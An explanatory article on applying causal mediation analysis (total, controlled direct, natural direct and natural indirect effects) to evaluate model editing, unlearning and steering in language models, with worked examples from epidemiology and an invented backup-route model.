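# Direct and mediated effects in judging whether a safety intervention on a language model worked

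## What is a safety intervention on a language model, and what does it mean for an effect to be mediated?

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to a trained language model so that it does less harm. They may correct a fact that the model gets wrong, try to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, or push the model towards truthful answers while it runs. They then retest the model and usually report that the intervention worked if the unwanted behaviour has become rare. Researchers can use causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics and epidemiology, to estimate how much of the intervention's effect came through a particular intermediate step and how much came by other routes. In a language model, the intermediate steps are internal parts of the network, which researchers can record and overwrite at will.

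### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a long series of additions. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. The numbers a component produces while processing a text are its activations. Activations change with the prompt, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

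Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that one set of a head's weights determines which positions it reads, and a separate set determines what it copies from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which certain patterns in the residual stream activate certain neurons, and each active neuron adds its own stored vector to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

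Because the stream is a sum, what a component writes can reach the output in two ways. It stays in the sum and contributes directly to the logits. Later layers also read it, which changes what they write. So a developer who alters one component also alters the input to everything after it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear away what earlier layers wrote.

### Editing, unlearning and steering

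Model editing changes a single stored fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, a method that can make a model say that Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris by changing one weight matrix in one middle-layer MLP. They first record the activation inside that MLP at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts, to use as a key. They then search for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris". Finally, they compute a small change to the matrix that ties this vector to the key and disturbs other associations as little as possible.

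Researchers usually score an edit on three measures. *Efficacy* is the share of edited questions that get the new answer, *generalisation* is the same share for paraphrases of those questions, and *specificity* measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) gives a typical set of test questions: one about which fictional universe Superman belongs to, a paraphrase of it, and one about baseball records. On one standard test, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2 to 99.8 per cent. Specificity is the least reliable of the three measures. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) argues that the usual protocols miss much of the change an edit causes elsewhere.

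Unlearning targets a whole body of knowledge, called the forget set. In privacy cases this may be a list of records, but in safety work it is more often a field. Safety unlearning is usually measured with WMDP, a set of four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. The first version also proposed an unlearning method, CUT. It runs the original model on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism" and takes the difference between the activations. It then trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations shifted in the novice direction, while a second training term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their old values. Li, Pan and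 colleagues found that updating the weights of three adjacent layers was enough.

On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Li and colleagues checked for other damage with MMLU, a general test of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, which later unlearning studies such as *ICCU* (2026) use for the same purpose. The average MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, but accuracy dropped steeply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the target.

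Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The developer adds a vector to the activations at some layer, and the remaining layers process the result. In Contrastive Activation Addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises, the developer runs many pairs of contrasting prompts, records the activations at one layer for both prompts in each pair, and averages the differences. The developer then adds this average at every token the model generates. A related method steers selected attention heads to make the model more truthful. Steering is meant to change behaviour for as long as the vector is added, not to change what the model knows. There is no settled test of whether it works. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) observes that research has focused mainly on building the vectors and much less on how to judge their reliability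 in use, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that the effect depends heavily on how strongly the vectors are applied.

### Treatment, mediator and total effect

The classic example of a mediated effect comes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The pill therefore raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another. Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* that the two effects may cancel. A study comparing women on the pill with women off it would then find no difference in thrombosis, even though the pill affected the risk by both routes.

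In mediation analysis, the pill is the treatment, thrombosis is the outcome, and pregnancy is a mediator, which means that the treatment changes it and it in turn changes the outcome. The total effect is the difference the pill makes to thrombosis when everything, including pregnancy, can change in response. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through the mediator, so what counts as direct depends on which mediator the researcher chooses. In Weinberger's account, the pill causes harm by producing a chemical in the blood, and a researcher who chose that chemical as the mediator would count the same harm as indirect.

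*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) explains why the direct effect is useful even though the total effect is easier to measure. The pill's direct action on the blood is a stable biological fact, but its total effect varies with marital status and anything else that changes a woman's chance of becoming pregnant. Among women who would not have become pregnant anyway, the pill does not protect by preventing pregnancy, and the harm remains. So a total effect of zero in one population is poor evidence that the pill is harmless in another.

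For a language model, let t be 0 for the original model and 1 for the model after the intervention. M(t) is the value that some internal part takes under t, and Y(t, m) is the test result under t when that part has the value m. Then:

Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For CUT on Zephyr, with biology accuracy as the outcome, this is 29.3 minus 65.5, or a fall of 36.2 points. An ordinary before-and-after test measures this quantity. Many choices of M are possible. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats every component between input and output as a possible mediator, from a whole layer down to a single neuron. It also includes directions in activation space that match no single neuron.

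CUT shows why the choice of mediator matters. If the mediator is the layers after the three retrained ones, its weights are unchanged, but its activations change because its input has changed. The fall of 36.2 points combines what the retrained layers wrote into the residual stream with how the later layers responded. Controlled and natural effects, which need their own definitions, are different ways of separating the two.

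### Patching and freezing

To separate them, researchers have to intervene on activations during a run. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the simplest procedure:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. This run is the donor.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", the recipient, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
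3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for other activations.

If "Paris" becomes more likely, the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The experiment can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that both are English sentences about a location. Ablation is a related but cruder method that overwrites the activation with zeros or an average.

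After a patch, everything downstream recomputes. Freezing prevents that for selected components: the researcher holds their activations at a recorded or fixed value while the rest of the model runs, so that they cannot respond to a change made elsewhere. Meng and colleagues used both operations together. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which damaged the model's answer, and then restored a single internal state to its undamaged value to see how much of the answer came back. In a further experiment they did the same with the MLP outputs frozen at their values from the noisy run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now achieved almost nothing, from which they concluded that its influence had travelled through the MLPs. (Machine-learning papers also speak of freezing weights, which means leaving them out of training. That is a different operation.)

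In these experiments the weights never change. The treatment is a change of prompt, such as replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre or a clean subject with a noisy one, and the results describe how one model arrives at an answer. To judge a safety intervention, we instead keep the prompt the same and compare the model before and after the intervention. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) does this by giving two models the same text and copying the residual stream at a chosen layer from one into the other. Steering is also an intervention in this sense, because the added vector is the treatment even though the weights stay the same.

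The two are easy to confuse because the code is nearly the same and papers call both "patching". But a result about prompts does not show what an intervention changed. Suppose a prompt experiment shows that a middle-layer MLP supplies "Seattle" when the original model processes "Space Needle". An unlearning method could have altered that MLP, or it could have left the MLP intact and trained a later layer to cancel its output. The prompt experiment cannot distinguish these cases because it was run on the original model.

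### Removal and suppression

That last possibility is the difference between removal and suppression. Removal leaves the model as if it had never had the capability, while suppression leaves the capability in place and blocks its expression. In unlearning research, the standard for removal is a retain-only model, which is trained on everything except the forget set. Lee and colleagues call it the gold standard. It is seldom available for large models because training one from scratch is too expensive, which is why cheaper unlearning methods exist. Researchers therefore build retain-only models mostly for small test cases with invented facts. The knowledge that WMDP tests is spread through the general training text, so building a retain-only model for it would require filtering the whole corpus and training again from scratch.

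Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked whether ordinary testing can tell suppression from removal. He taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people, then made versions that differed in a known way. A retain-only version never saw the facts about 48 of these people. In a suppressed version, he applied unlearning only to the upper layers and left the lower ones unchanged, so the facts were certain to remain encoded there. The two versions gave the right city about equally rarely. On a scale where 0.5 means that two models are indistinguishable and 1 means perfect separation, their answers scored between 0.52 and 0.55, and rewording the questions barely helped to separate them. The models are tiny by current standards, but one clear case is enough to show that ordinary testing can miss the difference.

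Whether suppression is good enough depends on who has access to the model. If a company serves the model only through its own interface, a block that withstands users' prompts may be enough. But outsiders who can fine-tune the model may recover knowledge that remains in it, as researchers have done in several studies.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering accuracy cannot establish full removal, so they also tested the model's internal activations. Zephyr's score of 29.3 is compatible with several different states of the network. The biological facts may be gone from every layer. The layers below the retrained ones may still encode them, as in Kaleem's suppressed models. Or the facts may remain in later MLPs whose weights the retraining didn't change, but which are inactive because they no longer receive the patterns that used to activate them. In that last case, a little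 fine-tuning that restored the old patterns would also restore the answers, and the test score could not have predicted this.

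## How do controlled direct, natural direct and natural indirect effects differ?

CUT lowered Zephyr's biology score. To work out how much of the fall came from the retrained layers and how much from the response of the later ones, a researcher needs results from situations that never arise in ordinary use, such as running the treated model with one component restored to its original state. Controlled direct, natural direct and natural indirect effects are all differences between two such results. They differ in the value at which the mediator is held and in whether the treatment or the mediator changes.

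### Four outcomes

Putting M(0) or M(1) in the place of m in Y(t, m) gives expressions such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment when the mediator has the value it would have had without treatment. There are four combinations:

- Y(0, M(0)) is the original model running normally.
- Y(1, M(1)) is the treated model running normally.
- Y(1, M(0)) is the treated model with the mediator put back to its original value.
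- Y(0, M(1)) is the original model with the mediator value taken from the treated model.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds the assumption that setting the mediator to the value it would have taken anyway doesn't change the outcome. Nobody can prove this in medicine, but in a neural network it serves as a test of the code, because overwriting an activation with its existing value must give exactly the same output.

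The effects are then:

| Effect | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Treatment and mediator |
| Controlled direct effect at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | Treatment only, mediator held at m |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Treatment only, mediator held at M(0) |
| Total natural indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | Mediator only, in the treated model |
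| Pure natural indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Mediator only, in the original model |

The natural effects come from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both treatments in turn. They called the natural direct effect the "pure" direct effect. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers then did not pursue these effects for nine years because the effects seemed to have no empirical content. In 2001 Pearl adopted the definition and renamed it, as Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. His 2001 paper revived the effects by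 giving conditions under which data could determine them.

Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, which is computed with the treatment absent. *A First Course in Causal Inference* and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) use the same term for the total indirect effect. The two can differ by a large amount, so readers have to check the formula when a source doesn't specify which one it means.

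### Two ways to split the total effect

Both decompositions come from adding and subtracting one of the mixed outcomes. With Y(1, M(0)) in the middle:

Total effect = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

= natural direct effect + total natural indirect effect

With Y(0, M(1)) in the middle:

Total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] + [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

= direct effect with the mediator at M(1) + pure natural indirect effect

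Both routes start at the original model and end at the treated one. One changes the treatment first and lets the mediator follow, while the other moves the mediator first. (Igelström and colleagues list the direct effect with the mediator at M(1) as the "total direct effect", a name that is easy to confuse with the total effect.)

The natural direct effect and the pure natural indirect effect come from different routes, so in general they do not add up to the total effect. What is missing is the interaction, the gap between the two indirect effects:

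Interaction = total natural indirect − pure natural indirect

= Y(1, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1))

Regrouping the same four terms shows that the interaction is also the gap between the two direct effects. Hence:

Total effect = natural direct + pure natural indirect + interaction

The interaction is zero if the treatment changes the outcome by the same amount at every value of the mediator, so that Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) is the same for every m. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* (De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues, 2014) attributes this condition to Robins and Greenland. When it holds, every controlled direct effect equals the natural direct effect, and the two indirect effects are equal. Older mediation studies relied on linear models without interaction terms, in which the condition holds automatically. In those models, the direct effect is one coefficient, and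 the indirect effect is the product of two others, the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome. The condition may not hold in a transformer, because its layers are not linear.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on how the researcher measures the outcome. Igelström and colleagues make this point about additive and multiplicative scales in epidemiology, and it also applies to logits and probabilities. Two components that write separately to the residual stream may have effects on the logits that add almost exactly. But the conversion from logits to probabilities is not linear, so the components will interact when the researcher scores the probability of the right answer.

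Pearl illustrates the difference between the two indirect effects with a training programme for students. The outcome is passing an exam and the mediator is doing more than three hours of homework a week. The programme raises the share of students who do this much homework from 40 to 75 per cent. Pass rates are:

| | Homework | No homework |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | 80% | 40% |
| No programme | 30% | 20% |

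Pearl assumes that no hidden factor affects both homework and exam results, so each of the four outcomes is a weighted average of two pass rates:

- Y(0, M(0)): 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × 20 = 24 per cent
- Y(1, M(1)): 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent
- Y(1, M(0)): 0.40 × 80 + 0.60 × 40 = 56 per cent
- Y(0, M(1)): 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5 per cent

The total effect is 46 points and the natural direct effect is 32. The total natural indirect effect is 14 points, about 30 per cent of the total effect, while the pure natural indirect effect is 3.5 points, or less than 8 per cent. In Pearl's wording, 30 per cent of the improvement is "owed to" the extra homework, because that much would disappear if the programme stopped encouraging it. Less than 8 per cent is "explained by" homework, because that is all the extra homework would achieve without the programme. The total indirect effect therefore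 measures how far the change in the mediator was necessary for the improvement, and the pure indirect effect measures how far it was sufficient. The two differ by 10.5 points because of interaction, as homework helps much more when students are also in the programme.

Pearl objects to calling the total version "the" indirect effect. If the indirect effect is defined as the total effect minus the direct effect, the two add up to the total effect by definition, and in his view the indirect effect is then redundant. It also describes the wrong change. Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) is the effect of returning a treated unit's mediator to its untreated value, with the sign reversed, whereas the total effect describes going from no treatment to treatment. This matters less for judging a safety intervention, because people will use the treated model and it is useful to know what a component contributes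 there. But the objection is a good reason to give the two versions of the indirect effect different names.

### Setting the mediator or leaving it as it was

Pearl distinguishes prescriptive and descriptive ways of holding a mediator fixed, using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect shows whether the drug helps under patients' present aspirin habits. Deciding whether to tell patients to take or avoid aspirin requires knowing the drug's effect at each prescribed aspirin dose. These are controlled direct effects, and they are prescriptive because the researcher sets the dose.

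The manufacturer may instead plan to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and need to know whether it would still work. The right comparison gives each patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin that patient would take without it. This yields the natural direct effect. Setting everyone's aspirin to zero would give the wrong answer, because patients would still take aspirin for headaches with other causes. The reading is descriptive because the researcher has to find out what each patient does when left alone. In Pearl's later article, the general rule is that controlled effects suit policies that set a variable to a value, while natural effects suit policies that weaken or block a mechanism.

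Natural indirect effects have practical uses too. Pearl describes a firm that wants to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing it has made a certain decision. The firm has not acted, but the competitor reacts as though it had, and the gain from that reaction is the pure natural indirect effect. If the firm instead made the decision and hid it from the competitor, its gain would be the natural direct effect.

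For a single person or prompt, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect at m = M(0). The two can differ when averaged over many people or prompts. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that a controlled effect holds the mediator at the same value for everyone, while a natural effect holds it at a value that varies between individuals. In the homework example, the programme's controlled direct effect is 50 points if every student does the homework and 20 if none does. The natural direct effect weights these by the shares of students who would and would not do the homework without the programme, which gives 0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 20 = 32 points.

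In a language model, prompts take the place of people. If a developer has decided to disable a component on every prompt, the controlled direct effect with that component set to zero measures what an edit would achieve in the model without it. The natural direct effect measures what the edit does when the component cannot react to it, so the component keeps the activation it had in the original model on each prompt. This requires a recorded value for each prompt instead of one constant.

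### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

A researcher can block the indirect route by holding the mediator constant. The direct route has no intermediate variable that the researcher has singled out, so, as Pearl observes, holding variables constant cannot block a direct effect.

The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays at 0 and the mediator moves from M(0) to M(1), exactly as much as the treatment would move it. Moving the mediator between two chosen values instead measures the mediator's effect on the outcome, whether or not the treatment ever moves the mediator that far. *A First Course in Causal Inference* rejects this as a definition of the indirect effect for that reason.

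Igelström and colleagues warn that when treatment and mediator interact, subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives a number with no meaningful causal interpretation. In the homework example, the total effect is 46 points and the controlled direct effect with homework is 50, which leaves −4. Read as an indirect effect, this would mean that the extra homework lowered the pass rate, but in the table homework raises the pass rate both with and without the programme. Subtracting the controlled direct effect without homework gives +26 instead. Neither difference measures how much of the programme's benefit came through homework.

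### The patient who takes aspirin only if treated

Pearl gives an extreme case of interaction. A patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the treatment works only when aspirin is present. Let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the patient takes aspirin. Then M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. Pearl leaves open what aspirin does by itself. If it does nothing, the outcomes are:

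- untreated, no aspirin: Y(0, 0) = 0
- treated, no aspirin: Y(1, 0) = 0
- untreated, aspirin: Y(0, 1) = 0
- treated, aspirin: Y(1, 1) = 1

The total effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 1, since the patient recovers if treated and not otherwise. The natural direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0, because the treatment can't work with aspirin held at its untreated level. The pure natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0, because aspirin alone doesn't cure anyone. The recovery therefore comes entirely from the interaction between the treatment and aspirin.

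The total natural indirect effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 1, which attributes the whole recovery to the aspirin's response to the treatment. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 1, which attributes the whole recovery to the treatment, and without aspirin it is 0. These results are consistent because the treatment and the aspirin were each necessary. Removing either one removes the whole benefit, so their shares can't add up to 100 per cent. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells another example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug first activates certain proteins and then needs them to attack the disease.

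### An invented model with a backup route

In the aspirin case both causes are needed, whereas with safety interventions the worry is that either of two routes may be enough on its own. The following model is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A language model can produce some dangerous information by a main route and a backup route. Its score on a test of this capability is:

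Score = min(100, main route + backup route)

In the original model the main route contributes 80 and the backup 0. Developers edit the weights of the main route so that it contributes 0. The backup, whose weights they did not touch, responds to the change in its input and now contributes 60. (Researchers call such a response self-repair.) The treatment is the edit and the mediator is the backup's contribution, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 60. The four outcomes are:

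- Y(0, M(0)) = min(100, 80 + 0) = 80
- Y(1, M(1)) = min(100, 0 + 60) = 60
- Y(1, M(0)) = min(100, 0 + 0) = 0
- Y(0, M(1)) = min(100, 80 + 60) = 100

An evaluator could draw a different report from each effect:

| Effect | Calculation | Points | What the evaluator might report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 − 80 | −20 | The edit cut the score by a quarter |
| Natural direct | 0 − 80 | −80 | The edit eliminated the capability |
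| Total natural indirect | 60 − 0 | +60 | The backup's response restored 60 points |
| Pure natural indirect | 100 − 80 | +20 | The backup adds only 20 points |
| Controlled direct, backup at 0 | 0 − 80 | −80 | Without the backup, the edit eliminates the capability |
| Controlled direct, backup at 60 | 60 − 100 | −40 | With the backup active, the edit costs 40 points |

The total effect of −20 can be decomposed in two ways. The natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect is −80 + 60 = −20. The direct effect with the backup at 60 plus the pure indirect effect is −40 + 20 = −20. The interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, or 60 − 20 = 40.

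Every calculation in the table is right, but "the edit eliminated the capability" is false of the model that users would get, which still scores 60. The natural direct effect usefully shows that the developers disabled the main route completely, but it misleads if the evaluator doesn't mention that the backup was held at its original value. The pure indirect effect understates the backup's importance, because the original model already scores 80 and has room for only 20 more points, whereas in the edited model the backup accounts for the whole score.

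All of the interaction comes from the cap at 100. Without it, Y(0, M(1)) would be 140, the pure indirect effect would be 60, like the total indirect effect, and the interaction would be zero. Accuracy on real tests is also capped, at 100 per cent, so if a model already answers most questions correctly, an extra source of knowledge can raise its score only a little.

The controlled direct effect depends on the value at which the evaluator holds the backup. It is −80 when the backup is held anywhere between 0 and 20. Above 20, it shrinks by one point for each point added to the backup. It reaches zero when the backup is at 100, because both models then reach the maximum score without the main route. Robins and Richardson note that the controlled direct effect of a medical treatment can likewise be zero at one value of the mediator and not at another. A zero at a single value therefore doesn't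 show that the edit did nothing to the main route.

Percentages of the total effect are no safer, so an evaluator does better to report the effects in points. In the homework example, both parts had the same sign as the total, so each could be described as a share of it. Here the signs differ, and the natural direct effect is 400 per cent of the total while the total indirect effect is −300 per cent. If the backup had contributed 80 instead of 60, the total effect would be zero and the shares would be undefined, as in the example of the birth-control pill whose two effects on thrombosis cancel.

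One way to avoid assigning the interaction to either side is to report it separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which starts from a controlled direct effect at some reference value. To this it adds the pure indirect effect and the interaction as defined above, which VanderWeele calls the mediated interaction. The last term, the reference interaction, is the natural direct effect minus the controlled one, and it corrects for the choice of reference value. With the backup's reference value at 0, the invented model gives:

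−80 (controlled direct) + 0 (reference interaction) + 40 (mediated interaction) + 20 (pure indirect) = −20

With the reference value at 60, the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction each become −40, and the other two terms stay the same. Changing the reference value only moves points between the first two terms.

Suppose we score a model's answer to a single question as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The original model answers correctly by its main route. The edit destroys that route, but the edited model still answers correctly because a backup takes over. Without the backup's response, the edited model fails, while the original model with the backup active succeeds. The total effect is therefore 0, the natural direct effect −1, the total indirect effect +1 and the pure indirect effect 0. By contrast, the treatment changed the aspirin patient's outcome even though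 the direct and pure indirect effects were both zero.

### Computing the effects with forward passes

Robins and Richardson, crediting Robins and Greenland, describe how one could observe Y(1, M(0)) for a person: withhold the treatment, observe the mediator, return the person to their state before the experiment, then give the treatment while setting the mediator to the observed value. They add that the return step is usually impossible, for instance when the outcome is death. A researcher with two copies of a model can carry out the return step by running the same prompt again, but this may not answer every objection to natural effects.

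For each prompt, four passes are enough for all the natural effects:

1. Run the original model, save the mediator's activations as M(0), and record the score. This gives Y(0, M(0)).
2. Run the treated model, save M(1), and record the score. This gives Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the treated model again, overwriting the mediator with M(0). The original model is the donor and the treated model the recipient. This gives Y(1, M(0)).
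4. Run the original model again, overwriting the mediator with M(1). Donor and recipient change places. This gives Y(0, M(1)).

In the invented example, the four passes return 80, 60, 0 and 100. Comparing passes 1 and 2 gives the total effect, 1 and 3 the natural direct effect, 2 and 3 the total indirect effect, and 1 and 4 the pure indirect effect. Calculating the interaction takes all four. A controlled direct effect takes two more passes, one through each model with the mediator set to the chosen m.

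Patching the original model's activations into the treated model gives the total indirect effect, and patching the treated model's activations into the original model gives the pure indirect effect. A researcher who has run only one of these experiments cannot tell how large the interaction is, and so cannot infer the other effect.

To measure these effects, the researcher must choose a mediator that the model computes after the intervention. If the developers edited layer 10 and the researcher chooses an attention head in layer 5, M(1) equals M(0) on the same text, and both indirect effects are zero by construction. The text must also be identical in every pass. When two models write their own answers, they soon produce different words, so activations saved at the twentieth token of each answer come from different sentences. On a four-choice test, the researcher can avoid this by comparing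 the probabilities of the four answer letters immediately after the question. For longer answers, the researcher can feed both models the same fixed text and measure the probability each assigns to it.

With more than one prompt, the researcher computes each effect for each prompt and then averages. The decompositions still hold for the averages because they are sums. But an average interaction of zero doesn't show that treatment and mediator act additively on every prompt. On some questions the answer may depend on both routes, and on others the model may have lost one of two routes that would each have been enough. Elsewhere the interaction may be negative, for example where the changed mediator disrupts the answer only when the edit is in place. Positive and negative values can cancel, so the values for individual prompts belong in the results alongside the mean.

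## Do the objections raised against natural effects in epidemiology apply to neural networks?

Statisticians call the mixed outcomes Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)) cross-world counterfactuals, because they depend on information from both a world in which a person received the treatment and one in which the same person did not. Some epidemiologists think researchers should avoid such quantities. Part of their argument does not hold for a neural network, because a researcher can run it again on the same input. The rest is about whether these quantities are useful, which rerunning the network does not settle.

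### The case against natural effects

The standard example is hormone replacement therapy and breast cancer. Women on the therapy see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, which find cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, argue that natural effects give no usable answer to how much of the excess in diagnosed cancer comes from the extra screening. Calculating the natural direct effect requires a woman's outcome on the therapy with the screening she would have had off it, and no woman is both on and off the therapy at the same time. In an ordinary trial, the untreated group shows what would have happened on average to the treated patients without treatment, but no group shows the average for this mixed outcome.

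Researchers have to infer the average of Y(1, M(0)) from how often M(0) takes each value and the average of Y(1, m) for each m. Combining these requires cross-world independence, the assumption that Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0) for every m. No study design can verify this assumption, according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018).

In Pearl's homework example, the figure of 56 per cent for Y(1, M(0)) relied on this assumption. Suppose instead that the 40 per cent of students who do homework unprompted also gain more from it. In the programme, 95 per cent of these students pass with homework, compared with 70 per cent of the others, and 40 per cent of each group pass without it. The programme's overall pass rates are still 80 per cent with homework and 40 per cent without, so an experiment that randomly assigns both the programme and the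 homework gives the same results as before. But Y(1, M(0)) is now 0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 40 = 62 per cent.

Naimi and colleagues also object that natural effects match no policy. A health service can offer every woman a mammogram, but it can't give women off the therapy the screening they would have had on it, because nobody knows what that would have been. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004) had already used the same example in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*. They also warned that if the natural indirect effect is 50 per cent of the total, blocking the mediator would not necessarily prevent 50 per cent of the cases that the exposure causes. In Pearl's original figures, the total natural indirect effect of homework was 14 points out of 46. Abolishing homework would lower the result for students in the programme by 30 points (from 70 to 40), because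 it would also stop the homework they would have done anyway.

Both papers consider controlled direct effects more useful for policy, but the size of a controlled direct effect can depend on the value at which the mediator is fixed. Kaufman and colleagues constructed a population in which the total effect was 47 points and the controlled direct effect was either 10 or 57, depending on that value. They accept that natural effects avoid this problem, and that the natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect.

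### Disabling a path as a policy

Pearl replies that people can block a path without setting any variable to a chosen value, as the manufacturer does by reformulating the drug that causes headaches. Similarly, if a law bars employers from asking about applicants' sex and they cannot learn it in other ways, sex no longer directly influences their hiring decisions, and any remaining disparity comes through qualifications. A legislator considering such a law would want to know the size of that indirect effect in advance.

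Robins and Richardson examine a similar example, a cigarette without nicotine. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in the smoke affects blood pressure. People who smoked the new cigarette would have the blood pressure of non-smokers but all the other harms of smoking, so their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)). Once the cigarette existed, a trial could check predictions of that outcome. In their view, the effect has a testable meaning here because removing nicotine is a manipulation of the treatment's ingredients. Looking for such a manipulation also helps researchers notice when none is plausible.

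The disagreement is partly philosophical. In *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations* (Richardson, Robins and Pearl, 2010), Robins and Richardson ask whether to accept assumptions that no randomised trial could confirm, even in principle. Pearl answers that physical laws give counterfactuals their meaning before anyone plans an intervention, as when Newton attributed the tides to the moon without thinking about moving it.

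Naimi and colleagues observe that anyone who explains in detail how to freeze a mediator ends up adding a new variable between treatment and mediator, and setting that variable. The result is a controlled direct effect in a larger causal diagram. Patching in a neural network works this way. The code contains a switch that passes on either the recomputed or the recorded activation, and the researcher sets the switch.

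### Running the same prompt again

Pearl said the difficulty arises because there is "no way to rerun history" and measure people under conditions they never experienced. A language model can be rerun, and with the same prompt, weights and settings it produces the same logits, apart from small rounding differences. Patching therefore measures Y(1, M(0)) directly, without assuming cross-world independence. In the homework example, this is like knowing which students work unprompted, which gives the 62 per cent directly. Such measurements are already routine for changes of prompt. For example, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports natural indirect effects from patching activations between runs on two prompts.

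Causal claims from patching still depend on other assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list several, including that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits and that the test score reflects the property of interest. They examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also found none in a larger count of 30 papers, but this is weaker evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details.

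A natural indirect effect can also be misread even when it is computed exactly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the natural indirect effect of one component includes its interactions with others. When they tested this on the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence, components whose importance depended on the state of other components either didn't show up or looked more important than they were.

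### Does the hybrid ever occur in use?

The policy objection is harder to answer. Y(1, M(0)) is the output of a treated model with activations copied in from the original. To offer that hybrid to users, a company would have to run both models on every prompt. An attacker who could run the original model to get its activations would not need the hybrid. The hybrid may also combine activations in a way that neither model does by itself. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) notes that interventions can push a model's representations outside their natural distribution. A lower score after patching may therefore reflect an unfamiliar mixture of activations rather than the loss of the mediator's contribution.

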